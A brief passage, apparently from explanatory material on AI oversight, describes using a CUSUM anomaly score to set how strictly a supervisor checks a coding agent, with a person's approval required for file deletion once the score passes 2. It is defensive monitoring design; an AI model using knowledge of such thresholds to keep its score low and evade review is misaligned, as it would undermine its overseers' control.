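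CUSUM can still help decide how strict the check should be. At step 14, the coding agent's sum is 3.3, which is below the alarm threshold of 5 but well above its usual level. The supervisor could let an agent with a sum near zero delete a temporary file after an automatic check, but require a person's approval when the sum is above 2.
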